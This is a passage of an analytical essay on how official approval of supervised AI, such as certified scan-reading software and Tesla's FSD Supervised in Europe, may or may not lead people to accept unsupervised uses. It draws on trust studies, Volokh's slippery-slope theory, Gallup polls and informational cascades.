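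*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, but did increase it among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This is what Volokh would expect, but it differs from Kara-Yakoubian's finding that even a totalitarian government's laws affected moral judgments. The difference may arise because people disapprove of lawbreaking under almost any government, whereas they can judge a seal only by its issuer's competence and honesty. The comparison between people who trust the issuer and those who don't is only suggestive, because the two groups may differ in other ways, including how they feel about AI.

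The mixed results may also depend on how much people trusted the system to begin with. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, reviews earlier work, some of which reports increased trust and some no effect. It describes one proposal that labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. Bayes' rule gives a similar result, since an approval from the stricter regulator in the earlier example moves someone from a probability of 0.9 to only about 0.96.

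OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used the system, a certificate raised their trust and made them less vigilant. These effects shrank once they had worked with it and seen how reliable it was. For products that people use every day, experience may soon outweigh the certificate. But a hospital usually signs the contract for software before its staff have much experience with it. Most voters will never use an AI system that reads scans, so their opinion of it may rest on the certificate for years.

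The drop in vigilance is a particular problem for systems that officials approve on condition that a person supervises them. If the certificate makes the supervisor less attentive, the system gets less checking than officials assumed when they approved it. Part of the move from step A to step B would then happen without anyone approving step B or even deciding that it was acceptable. One experiment on bacteria is weak evidence for this, though it fits Hoeft and colleagues' finding that fewer people looked up the consequences of a choice when somebody had asked them to make it.

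There is less evidence on whether people's trust matches what a certificate covers. Wischnewski and colleagues found that, of the kinds of seal they compared, participants understood verification seals the least but wanted them the most, so demand for a certificate evidently doesn't depend on knowing what it certifies. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found a clearer mismatch. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three scenarios and rate the technology. The choice of word made no significant difference to the scenario judgments, but people who had read about trustworthy AI expected it to be easier to use and considered it more benevolent. The label implies neither ease of use nor good intentions, so people seem to have interpreted "trustworthy" using what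 they know of trustworthy people.

Both groups in that experiment read a favorable word, so it can't show how either compares with no label. It does suggest that an issuer's choice of adjective can imply things that no tester has checked, so "reliable" would be the safer word on a certificate.

None of these studies reports whether people who trust a certified system would also accept it for a use outside the certificate, which is the question that matters most for a slippery slope. They report trust, willingness to use the system, vigilance and similar ratings. Scharowski et al. compared high-stakes and low-stakes uses, but labels were available for both, so participants didn't have to decide whether approval for one use extended to the other. A test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could tell half the participants that an agency had certified a scan-reading system for use under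 a radiologist's supervision, tell the other half nothing about certification, and ask everyone whether the system should issue reports without supervision.

A label's effect on later decisions might depend on what people start to trust when they see it. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant distinguished "trust in AI in general" from trust in a label as a guide to one model's performance. A buyer who came to trust AI in general would be more willing to accept the next product before anyone had tested it, while a buyer who trusted the label only as a guide to one model would need a new label for the next.

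## How approval of one step is extended to the next

An approval starts a slippery slope only if people extend their good opinion of the approved use to a use that no official has examined. A hospital manager, for example, may trust a certified scan-reading program and still refuse to let it work alone. Whether people extend their good opinion depends mostly on why they think officials approved the first use.

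### The reason people see behind an approval

The Volokh Conspiracy uses red-light cameras to explain how approval of one step can extend to the next. Suppose a city installs cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, and residents take this as a sign that the cameras are a good idea. Some conclude that the government may use cameras to enforce traffic laws if it photographs only the people breaking them. Others conclude that the government may record whatever people do in public. Later the city proposes cameras on every street to deter crime. These would film everybody, so only the broader conclusion supports them. The red-light cameras may therefore make the residents who drew that conclusion more willing to accept city-wide surveillance, without changing the opinions of the others.

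It can be hard to predict which reason people will infer. In 1785 James Madison opposed a tax to support Christian ministers, warning that a government able to take three pence for religion could go on to compel conformity in everything. The bill's preamble supported both a broad and a narrow reading. Its drafters wrote that religious instruction improves morals and keeps the peace, which could justify almost any religious compulsion. They also wrote that no Christian denomination would rank above another, which justifies much less. Volokh thinks Madison may have been right to plan for the broad reading, because even a small chance of a very bad later step can be a reason to oppose the first one.

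He also expects the inferred reason to broaden over time. While people are debating a law, they tend to associate it with the main argument for it. Years later they may have forgotten the debate, and anyone promoting a new law can claim that the old one rested on a broader principle. If he is right, an experiment that measures people's opinions ten minutes after they learn of an approval will miss much of the effect.

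People who agree about the approval can also disagree about which next step resembles it. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* gives an example of how resemblance can shift. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because of its shape, but an orange isn't like a cigar. Likewise, a car that steers while the driver watches is much like a car with nobody watching if you compare their software, but the two have little in common if you compare who will brake when the software fails.

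### Reasons that people forget

People can misread a court decision even though the court publishes its reasons, which should make it harder to misread than a city's purchase of cameras. Volokh's main example is Smith v. Maryland, the 1979 telephone case that both sides cited when Congress debated the tracking of web pages. The Supreme Court gave three reasons for letting the government record dialed numbers without a warrant. It said the numbers reveal little about a conversation. It argued that callers don't really expect the numbers to stay secret, since they know the telephone company records them and see their long-distance calls on the monthly bill. And it held that nobody can legitimately expect privacy for information he voluntarily gives to someone else.

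By 2001 the argument about what callers expect had dropped out of the debate. Volokh thinks it didn't apply to the internet, because nobody got a monthly bill listing the web pages they had read. If people had remembered the argument, they might well have resisted the comparison with telephones. Instead they seemed to think the police needed no warrant for records that revealed little and were held by a third party.

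This is a plausible reading of the debate, but people may leave out an argument they remember. Supporters of tracking had an obvious motive to ignore this one because it didn't help them. The opponents' silence is better evidence of forgetting, since they had a motive to raise it. But opponents may simply have preferred their point that web pages show what a person is reading about.

Volokh has a better-documented case in Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that free speech wouldn't protect a man who falsely shouts fire in a theater and causes a panic. Volokh searched a news database for stories from before 2002 that used the phrase about shouting fire in a theater and found 333. Adding "falsely" to the search reduced that to 72. Some of the results were irrelevant, but roughly four in five writers seem to have dropped the word that makes the shout punishable. Without "falsely," the remark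 becomes a general argument for restricting alarming speech, and the mayor of Gary, Indiana, used the shortened remark against a Ku Klux Klan rally.

An explicit limit on a decision doesn't always stop people from extending it. In Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard, a performer sued a broadcaster for televising his entire act. The Supreme Court stressed that it wasn't deciding whether people may control ordinary uses of their names or likenesses, yet lawyers regularly cite the case as if it had decided that. Volokh suggests that a judge who cares strongly about free speech might vote against a new exception to it in close cases, because others may later oversimplify the exception. A regulator could likewise reject a borderline product, but patients or drivers would then go without something the regulator thinks is probably worth having.

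### When several approvals merge into one rule

People who follow a subject loosely see many decisions over the years and remember what they have in common. The Volokh Conspiracy illustrates this with intellectual property. Copyright law lets an author control her wording but leaves everyone free to use her ideas and facts. The right of publicity lets a celebrity stop advertisers from using his name but doesn't stop journalists or biographers. Because the limits differ from law to law, each new law reminds people that the government may let somebody own words and images, but reminds them of only one set of limits. Volokh thinks this is why some courts and commentators came to accept property rights in almost any information, including bare facts.

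His evidence consists of arguments that lawyers and legislators made, and some of them may have wanted the broader right from the start. But his reasoning suggests that people may remember a uniform condition on AI approvals better than conditions tailored to each product, even if the tailored ones are safer. Suppose a health agency approves one program to read X-rays if a radiologist signs each report, another to rank emergency calls from adults only, and a third to adjust insulin doses within a preset range. People who hear about all three may remember only that the agency lets AI make medical decisions. If the agency had required a clinician's signature in every case, the approvals would have had the signature in common, and each new one would have made it more familiar.

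Exceptions to a rule can also accumulate. Police searches, for instance, need a warrant except in certain situations. Volokh expects the first exception or two to do little harm, because people still think there is a rule. After enough of them, some people will conclude that little of the rule is left. The danger is smaller if every exception has the same obvious reason, such as an emergency, because people can then remember them all as one. A government might require a person to approve every action an AI system takes, then exempt one kind of system because it is fast, another because it is cheap and a third because it is already in use. The requirement would probably stop influencing opinion sooner than if all the exemptions were for emergencies.

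### How much an approval of A should change belief in B

Suppose someone thinks a supervised car is as likely to be safe as not. As Bayes' rule showed, an approval by the stricter of the two imaginary regulators should raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.75. Let B be the same car with nobody watching. She thinks B has a 0.6 chance of being safe if A is safe, and a 0.2 chance if A isn't. (B could be safe when A isn't if, say, bored drivers grab the wheel at the wrong moment.) Her belief in B is then:

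P(B safe) = 0.6 × P(A safe) + 0.2 × [1 − P(A safe)]

Her belief in B is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 before the approval and 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.50 after it. Her belief in A rises by 0.25, but her belief in B rises by only 0.10, because the rise in A is multiplied by the difference between 0.6 and 0.2. If that difference were zero, the approval of A would not change her belief in B. Even if she became certain that A was safe, her belief in B would only reach 0.6.

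The effect shrinks again at the next step. If B is related to a still more autonomous car C in the same way, the approval of A raises her belief that C is acceptable from 0.36 to 0.40. A single approval can't take a reasonable person very far down a slope unless officials also approve the steps in between.

People can go wrong here in several ways, and the size of the mistake depends on which one they make.

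| What the person does with the approval of A | Belief that B is safe |
|---|---|
| Hasn't heard of it | 0.40 |
| Allows for the difference between A and B | 0.50 |
| Forgets the driver and thinks the regulator passed B | 0.67 |
| Gives B the same trust as A | 0.75 |
| Takes the supervision condition as a warning about B | 0.33 |

The 0.67 comes from starting with a 0.40 probability that B is safe and applying the regulator's record directly to B. Of 1,000 such cars, 400 would be safe. The regulator would pass 360 of those and 180 of the 600 unsafe ones, so two thirds of the 540 cars it passed would be safe.

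The last row also assumes, again with invented figures, that the regulator requires a supervising driver for 80 percent of the approved cars that would be unsafe alone and 40 percent of those that would be safe alone. Someone who has reached 0.50 and then learns of the condition should lower her belief to 0.33, below where she started. So an approval with a condition attached can be evidence against the next step, if people notice the condition and think the regulator had a reason for it. If the regulator requires a driver for every car it approves, the condition carries no information and her belief should stay at 0.50.

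Official approval of an AI system usually has more than one limit. Suppose an agency approves version 4 of a program for reading chest X-rays in hospitals, provided that a radiologist checks every scan. A buyer who forgets that the approval covers only version 4 will install version 5 without asking whether anybody has tested it. A buyer who forgets that it covers only hospitals may use the program in a small clinic with an older X-ray machine. A buyer who forgets that it requires a radiologist will expect the program alone to perform as well as the program and the radiologist did together.

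Suppose the program misses the tumor in 80 of 1,000 scans that show one, and the radiologist catches 60 of those. Together they miss 20, which the agency found acceptable. Without the radiologist, the program misses 80, four times as many, although nobody has altered it or said anything false about it. The radiologist would also have caught some of the errors that a new version or an old machine introduced, so forgetting about supervision makes it more dangerous to forget the other two limits.

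### How a new step comes to look moderate

People may also accept B because A has changed which options they compare it with. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* uses handgun bans as an example. At first, the choices might be no ban, a ban on small, cheap handguns, or a ban on all handguns, and the total ban looks extreme. Once small, cheap handguns are banned, the choices may become keeping that ban, banning all handguns, or banning all firearms, which puts the total handgun ban in the middle.

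Psychologists call the preference for middle options extremeness aversion. In one experiment that Volokh cites, researchers asked people whether a low-end or a mid-level camera was the better deal, and half chose the mid-level one. When other people were also shown a high-end model, they preferred the mid-level camera to the low-end one by more than two and a half to one, though adding a third camera shouldn't change which of the other two is the better deal. Volokh reports that other researchers found the same pattern among mock jurors making legal decisions.

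A city that allows supervised cars might similarly stop discussing whether to allow self-steering at all and start choosing between supervised cars, unsupervised cars and cars without a steering wheel. But the comparison with the experiment is loose. The people choosing cameras could choose the low-end model throughout, and the new expensive option changed their preferences. Nobody needs an approval to propose a more extreme option, so an advocate of unsupervised cars could get the same benefit by persuading somebody to campaign for cars without steering wheels. The old option also doesn't always disappear. For example, Congress let the assault-weapons ban lapse.

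### From same-sex marriage to polygamy

Testing whether official approval of one step changes opinion about the next is easier if someone named the next step in advance and pollsters then kept asking about it. Polygamy is the closest case. Volokh (2005), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, asked whether recognizing same-sex marriage would make American law more likely to recognize polygamy one day.

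Volokh, who supported same-sex marriage, thought that whether legalizing it would lead people to accept polygamy depended on the principle they took from it. People who accept same-sex marriage because it's none of their business whom others marry gain a reason to accept polygamy, while those who accept it because marriages between two people are good for society do not. He also thought legalization would weaken an easily understood argument against polygamy, that marriage should remain what it has traditionally been. But he expected the chance of legal polygamy to rise only "from minuscule to merely very small," because polygamists had few allies on either the left or the right.

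Gallup has asked Americans since 2003 whether polygamy is morally acceptable. The table shows the percentage who said yes, alongside their answers about three other behaviors. The 2026 figures are from Arnold (2026), in *Gallup poll*.

| Year | Polygamy | Gay or lesbian relations | Having a baby outside marriage | Married people having an affair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7 | 44 | 51 | 6 |
| 2010 | 7 | 52 | 54 | 6 |
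| 2011 | 11 | 56 | 54 | 7 |
| 2015 | 16 | 63 | 61 | 8 |
| 2016 | 14 | 60 | 62 | 10 |
| 2020 | 20 | 66 | 66 | 9 |
| 2022 | 23 | 71 | 70 | 9 |
| 2026 | 19 | 62 | 58 | 7 |

Acceptance of polygamy more than tripled between 2003 and 2022, while same-sex marriage went from illegal everywhere in the country to legal everywhere. Volokh's critics in 2005 could easily have dismissed a prediction of this change as alarmism. The change is roughly what an attitude-altering slope would produce, but there are several reasons to doubt that the marriage laws caused it.

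Acceptance of polygamy was two points lower in the first survey after the nationwide ruling than in the survey a few weeks before it, a drop within the margin of error. Frank Newport's *Understanding the Increase in Moral Acceptability of Polygamy* (Gallup, 2020) compares the surveys of 2003–2006 with those of 2018–2020. Acceptance of polygamy rose by 13 points, from 6 to 19 percent. More importantly, acceptance of divorce, of sex between unmarried people and of having a baby outside marriage rose by about the same amount, though no landmark ruling during those years had endorsed having babies outside marriage. Newport thinks the most plausible explanation is that Americans were becoming more liberal about sex and family life in general, which could also have helped to bring about same-sex marriage.

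Support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2022, even though no state has stopped recognizing it. By May 2026, support had dropped six points from its peak, to 65 percent, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). Acceptance of polygamy and of having a baby outside marriage also fell. Because these attitudes rose together and then fell together while the law stayed the same, something other than the law is probably moving them.

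Gallup also considered narrower explanations, including television and the wording of its question. *Moral Acceptance of Polygamy at Record High* (2017) notes that *Sister Wives*, a popular series about a polygamous family, began in 2010, but it can't establish that the series changed anyone's views. Gallup defined polygamy as a husband having more than one wife until 2010, and as a married person having more than one spouse from 2011. The new wording may explain some of the jump from 7 to 11 percent in 2011, but not the later rise.

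The third explanation, that fewer Americans are married and unmarried people are more accepting of polygamy, accounts for very little. The married share of the population fell from 53 to 49 percent, and the difference in acceptance between married and unmarried people was 10 points by the end, so the decline in marriage could have added only about 0.4 points (4 percent of 10).

The slippery-slope explanation also doesn't easily explain why the biggest supporters of gay rights aren't the biggest supporters of polygamy. In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, a report on the 2026 survey, Democrats were 46 points more likely than Republicans to accept gay or lesbian relations. But 17 percent of Democrats accepted polygamy, compared with 27 percent of independents. This pattern may not last, because each group contains only a few hundred people and Democrats' acceptance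 of polygamy had dropped 10 points in a year.

The polls can't rule out that same-sex marriage made polygamy a little more acceptable. But their results can be explained without that effect, and even if it was real, most Americans never came to accept polygamy. Gallup also tells people to answer regardless of whether they think the behavior should be legal, so the polls don't measure support for recognizing polygamous marriages, which was Volokh's step B. His forecast on that question looks right so far. Utah's House of Representatives voted for higher penalties for polygamists in 2017. By 2020 the state had reduced the offense from a felony to a misdemeanor if no force or coercion is involved, but polygamy was still illegal in all 50 states.

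### Equal treatment and assisted dying

Step B can follow step A even if nobody changes their mind. Volokh shows this with a hypothetical electorate that needs a 60 percent vote to change its marriage law. The voters can keep traditional marriage only, add same-sex marriage, or add both same-sex marriage and polygamy.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
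| 10% | Traditional only | Add same-sex | Add both |
| 30% | Traditional only | Add both | Add same-sex |
| 15% | Add same-sex | Traditional only | Add both |
| 15% | Add same-sex | Add both | Traditional only |
| 30% | Add both | Add same-sex | Traditional only |

If somebody proposes adding same-sex marriage and polygamy together at the start, only 45 percent prefer this to traditional marriage, and the proposal fails. Adding same-sex marriage alone gets 60 percent and passes. Once it is law, 60 percent would rather add polygamy than leave things as they are. The deciding voters are the 30 percent who like tradition best but think that a law recognizing one kind of nontraditional marriage should recognize the other. A return to traditional marriage would then get only 55 percent, which is not enough to pass, so polygamy stays.

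A company that has to pay someone to supervise its software will complain if a competitor's similar product is exempt. A regulator might then drop the requirement because the two rules look inconsistent, without believing that either product is safe unsupervised. Volokh calls this an equality slippery slope, and it may matter more for AI than changes in belief.

Something similar seems to have happened with euthanasia in the Netherlands. Volokh quotes the scholar Walter Wright, who wrote in 2000 that Dutch courts had gone from acquitting doctors in cases of lasting physical suffering to acquitting them in cases of temporary psychological distress, from terminal to chronic illness, and from voluntary to involuntary euthanasia. According to Wright, the main argument for these extensions was that it would be unfair to allow euthanasia for some patients and deny it to others in very similar situations.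 The earlier decisions clearly influenced the later ones, but judges are supposed to treat like cases alike, so the sequence is poor evidence that the public, or even the judges, had come to think better of euthanasia.

In 1996 a US federal appeals court accepted the same argument. It reasoned that because dying patients on life support may have it removed, those not on life support must be free to take lethal drugs that a doctor prescribes. The Supreme Court reversed the decision the next year.

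Opinion in the United States hasn't moved much either. In 2001, 49 percent of Americans told Gallup that doctor-assisted suicide was morally acceptable. The figure has since ranged between 45 and 57 percent. Arnold reports that it was 49 percent again in 2026, although California and several other states had legalized assisted dying by then. If legalizing step A in some states hardly changes national opinion of A, there's little change to carry over to B. Opinion may have changed more within those states, which the national figures wouldn't show.

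### Whether people can still tell the steps apart

One objection is that people who can tell A from B today will still be able to tomorrow. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* calls this the automaton objection, because a slippery-slope argument seems to treat later decision-makers as machines that can't help doing the wrong thing. Volokh answers that other people may not see the difference.

People often do see the difference between one step and the next, though. In 1872 the Tennessee Supreme Court refused to recognize an interracial marriage from another state, predicting that recognition would force Tennessee to accept father-daughter and polygamous marriages too. American law eventually accepted interracial marriage but still refuses the other two. Volokh himself cites the case as a predicted slide that did not happen. People remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't,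 so a list of famous slides probably makes slippery slopes seem more common than they are.

Lister thinks the risk of a slippery slope depends partly on the reasons people give for the first step. If a court allows same-sex marriage because everyone has a fundamental right to marry as they choose, a later court will find it harder to refuse polygamy. If it does so because the old law discriminated by sex, its reasoning doesn't help a man who wants a second wife, since the law refuses him because he is already married and would also refuse a woman who wanted a second husband. Supporters of the first step can therefore make the next one less likely by being clear about why they support the first. An official who approves a self-driving car because "a trained driver is ready to take over" gives less support to the next step than one who praises how well the car drives.

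Some limits are also easier to see than others. Anyone can tell whether there is a person in the driver's seat, so the public should remember this limit better than a limit on software versions, which few owners will ever check. But a patient can't tell from a report whether a radiologist spent five minutes on her scan or clicked "approve" without looking.

Lister also worries about people seeing slippery slopes that aren't there. Suppose supervised cars would prevent many crashes, but voters block them for fear that they'll lead to unsupervised ones. If the slope was never slippery, those voters have given up a good policy for nothing. He points out too that if everyone reasons this way, people who might have been occasional allies become permanent opponents. Someone who supports A but not B would normally side with B's supporters on A and against them on B, but if she thinks A leads to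 B, she'll oppose them on both. He therefore suggests a general presumption against slippery-slope arguments unless they meet strict conditions, including a plausible account of the mechanism and good reason to think that nothing can make the slope less slippery.

### When it is good to learn from the first step

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* discusses another objection to slippery-slope arguments, which is that they assume today's opinion of B is better than tomorrow's. People may change their minds about B because A taught them something. If supervised cars turn out well, for example, people who come to favor unsupervised ones may just be better informed than before.

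Volokh accepts that this can happen, as in his organ market example. He says someone who opposes B should still support A if she has reason to doubt her own judgment that B is bad and is fairly confident that, if A leads other people to think B is good, she will come to think so too. Otherwise, she should count the risk of B against A, because others might adopt B while she still thinks it is a mistake.

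The second condition is more demanding because it depends on what will persuade the others. Suppose a fleet of supervised cars drives a million miles and crashes twice, while the drivers intervene 400 times because they think a crash is coming. A voter who hears only about the two crashes concludes that the cars no longer need drivers, while one who also hears about the interventions wants to know how many of them prevented a crash. If most voters will hear only about the crashes, someone who opposes unsupervised cars can't expect to agree with the conclusion they draw. She has much less to fear from approving supervised cars if the approval also requires the manufacturer to publish every intervention, because all the voters would then judge unsupervised cars on the same record.

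## Approval of Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, steers, brakes and accelerates from door to door while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first European regulator to approve it. Tesla also wants to run cars that need no supervision, so it is already clear what step B would be.

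### What RDW approved

RDW announced that a car with FSD Supervised "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that they are watching the road and are able to take the wheel immediately. If drivers keep looking away, the system warns them and eventually locks them out of using it temporarily. RDW added that the European version isn't comparable with the American one.

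RDW described its evidence in June in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Over 18 months, its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs, spending more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with the system in Europe, and compared test cars running FSD Supervised with Tesla's newest models without it. RDW said it had checked how Tesla collected its data and that its own experts had reviewed the statistics, but it has not published the test results.

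In April RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems," but by June it was saying "at least as safe as." RDW gave no reason for the change. The new wording came after questions in the Dutch parliament. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that the agency was also denying around that time that Tesla had given it misleading data. The weaker wording is closer to the legal test, which requires a new technology to be at least as safe as what the rules already allow. It also fits the evidence better, since comparing Teslas with other Teslas can't show that the system is safer than another maker's.

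In both versions, the justification for the claim is strict monitoring of the driver, which doesn't apply to a driverless car.

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents." If there were none, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below about one per 8 million kilometers. But ordinary traffic in western Europe kills fewer than one person per 100 million kilometers, so the Dutch figure is almost no evidence about fatal crashes. RDW didn't define "relevant," and TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* raises the question of what the other incidents were. The record also covers the car and its driver together, as with the scan-reading program and its radiologist, and RDW didn't say in its June explanation how often drivers had to intervene.

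### What Tesla and the news made of it

Tesla repeatedly named dates for the approval before RDW had decided. RDW normally doesn't comment on applications, because the information can affect share prices, but it replied when Tesla Europe posted another expected date on X. It confirmed that the assessment was in its final phase and said it would decide after reviewing all the results, but gave no date. heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) describes a months-long tug-of-war over such announcements.

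When a company announces in advance that regulators will approve its car, the decision looks like a formality. By Bayes' rule, people who see it as a formality should learn little from the approval. But they may take the company's confidence as a sign that the car is good.

RDW's statement that the car isn't self-driving had limited effect on how journalists described it. A Reuters report, reposted by World Auto Forum as *Tesla’s supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*, called the product "self-driving software with required human supervision." In Finland, the transport agency Traficom (2026) wrote on June 23 that a car with the system "is not self-driving." Two days later, a Finnish motoring magazine ran a headline saying that Teslas might soon drive independently in Finland (Siltala, 2026, *Traficom suuren päätöksen edessä*). When Finland accepted the system in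 November, a Swedish headline described self-driving Teslas as a step closer (Karlsson, 2026, *Ett steg närmre självkörande Tesla i EU*).

Articles under such headlines usually explain that the driver must supervise, so a careful reader would not be misled. The headlines show what people were likely to see, but we don't know how many took them as a verdict on self-driving.

Some coverage also overstated how new the approval was. The Next Web (2026) called Tesla the first carmaker with a hands-free approval of this kind in Europe, although RDW's announcement lists earlier approvals for BMW and Ford. Those approvals covered motorways, whereas Tesla's system also works hands-free in cities. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, called it misleading to present a supervised system as a unique achievement.

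Germany's transport ministry called the product's name somewhat misleading. In October Tesla began using the name Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites, and on November 3 RDW approved the new name for the car's display and manual. Some headlines changed too, such as Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026), but two weeks later The Star ran a Reuters story under the headline *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

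### Eleven countries accept the Dutch approval

FSD Supervised doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, the international rule on driver assistance, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, an exemption for technology that existing rules don't cover. An Article 39 approval is provisional and at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states may accept it for their own roads before the EU decides, without repeating the tests.

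By late November, eleven countries had done so: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) summarizes this list from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group that opposes the approval. The list is consistent with the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), which refers to the Netherlands and "nearly a dozen other countries." Reports of twelve countries include the Netherlands.

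These governments differed in how much they examined the system themselves. The Danish, Czech and Croatian entries below are less certain than the others because they come from *Le FSD de Tesla est déjà autorisé dans 8 pays européens* (2026), an article on the French popular site Demotivateur.

| Country | Accepted in | What it did or said |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | June | Analyzed the technical documents itself before following RDW |
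| Czech Republic | September | Had said in June that it preferred to wait for a common EU position |
| Croatia | September | Had said 19 days earlier that it did not yet accept the approval |
| Finland | November | Examined the system for months, and accepted it after Tesla changed the name and speed settings |
| Italy | November | Reviewed technical feasibility, and still requires hands on the wheel |

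A minister can accept the Dutch approval without changing his opinion of the system. He may want to please Tesla owners, look modern, or keep his country from being last. Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving* reports a practical reason that Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, gave Reuters: the agency wanted drivers to be able to use the system before the harshest winter weather. EU law also made acceptance easy, since one agency had already done the testing. The spread from one country to twelve is therefore weak evidence that the Dutch approval changed anybody's opinion of the system.

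### Why twelve approvals are not twelve tests

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades. People face the same decision one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not the evidence they had. At some point it becomes reasonable for people to follow the others regardless of their own evidence. Later choices then add no information, though each still seems to be further evidence in favor of the same option.

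The stricter of the two imaginary regulators, which approves 90 percent of safe systems and 30 percent of unsafe ones, shows how this happens. After two such regulators independently approve a system, the probability that it is safe rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A third then runs its own test, and the system fails. An unsafe system is seven times as likely to fail as a safe one, so the probability drops to about 0.56.

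If the third regulator approves anything that is more likely safe than not, it will approve the system despite the failed test. The fourth knows that the third would have approved whatever the test result, so it learns nothing from that approval and is in the same position. All the later regulators then approve too.

| | Twelve independent tests | Cascade after two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is safe after twelve approvals | More than 0.99999 | 0.9 |
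| Chance that all twelve approve an unsafe system | About 1 in 2 million | About 1 in 11 |

The cascade depends on the low threshold for approval. A third regulator that wanted to be 90 percent sure would refuse the system at a probability of 0.56, and the fourth would take that refusal as a warning. Cascades also break easily, because a little new evidence can outweigh twelve approvals that rest on two tests. If one of the later countries published its test results along with its decision, the others could judge the results for themselves.

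The European approvals may carry even less information than those in this model, where every country runs a test. A country that accepted the Dutch approval without examining the car adds no information. Denmark's review adds some, since a second reader may notice a mistake in the reasoning, but reading RDW's documents can't reveal a crash that RDW's tests missed.

Most people hear only how many countries allow the system. A reader who sees that it is already legal in twelve may imagine that twelve agencies each ran their own tests, and become nearly certain that it is safe.

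### The objections, and what they changed

Some officials assessed the system themselves. In June, Traficom viewed it positively overall but listed several concerns. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to find it again before he can correct a sudden mistake by the system, and he must do so while watching the traffic, when the wheel may be turning. The software would also overtake on winding two-way roads, though Tesla's manual warns that it performs less well on sharp curves.

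The main complaint was about speed. Drivers could set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 percent, supposedly to keep up with traffic or cope with a misread sign. Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the EU shouldn't approve the system unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed the limit. In July the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested it in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. The system broke the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, with an average speed of 44 km/h, just under the 45 km/h the setting allowed. It also often displayed the wrong limit and tried to overtake cyclists on streets reserved for them.

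These objections led to changes. On October 6, Germany's transport minister announced an agreement with Tesla to cap the margin at 10 percent, and promised to support EU approval. RDW approved the cap on November 3, along with a reset to zero each time the car starts. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the agency called these changes minor and said the approval remained valid for the same use. Later that month it approved warning inattentive drivers sooner and requiring drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

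In a 30 km/h zone, the cap lowers the highest permitted setting from 45 to 33 km/h. This should prevent most of the speeding that Johanna.be recorded, if the car reads the limit correctly. ETSC still objects because it believes UN Regulation 171 forbids any preset margin.

The product became more restricted in the seven months after its approval. On an attitude-altering slope we would expect the opposite, at least among officials, who should have found each loosening easier to accept. Germany and France didn't treat the Dutch approval as settling the matter. France refused to accept it in July and began testing two cars itself in September. On December 4 its transport minister said that France would vote for EU approval, but by then Tesla had met several of France's objections, so the Dutch decision may not be what persuaded him.

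### The vote in Brussels

The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of national vehicle experts, decides on EU approval. For a proposal to pass, 15 or more of the 27 countries must vote yes, and together they must contain no less than 65 percent of the EU's people. The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. Officials moved its next meeting from December 1 to December 15, 2026, and the draft agenda listed a "possible vote". As of December 4, the committee had not voted.

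Even if all twelve countries that allow the system voted yes, along with Germany and France, there would be only 14 votes in favor. A country that has accepted the Dutch approval doesn't have to vote yes, as Finland has pointed out. Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission was drafting a decision but had written that everyone involved wanted further technical changes first.

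Under this procedure, a rejection would oblige the Netherlands to withdraw its approval within six months, and the approvals that depend on it would end too. By September 1, more than 70,000 drivers in the first five countries were using the system, according to Tesla figures that ETSC cites. Committee members who doubt the system may hesitate to take it away from these drivers. ETSC says it knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has ever rejected, and that the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority. If so, a yes vote would add little evidence of safety to what RDW has already provided.

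A yes vote would also oblige the Commission to adapt the general rules to the new technology, and Traficom expects every manufacturer to be able to use those rules after about two years. A skeptic could reasonably call this a slippery slope, but the wider permission would follow from a legal obligation, so nobody would have to argue for it or change their mind about hands-free driving.

### From supervised to unsupervised driving

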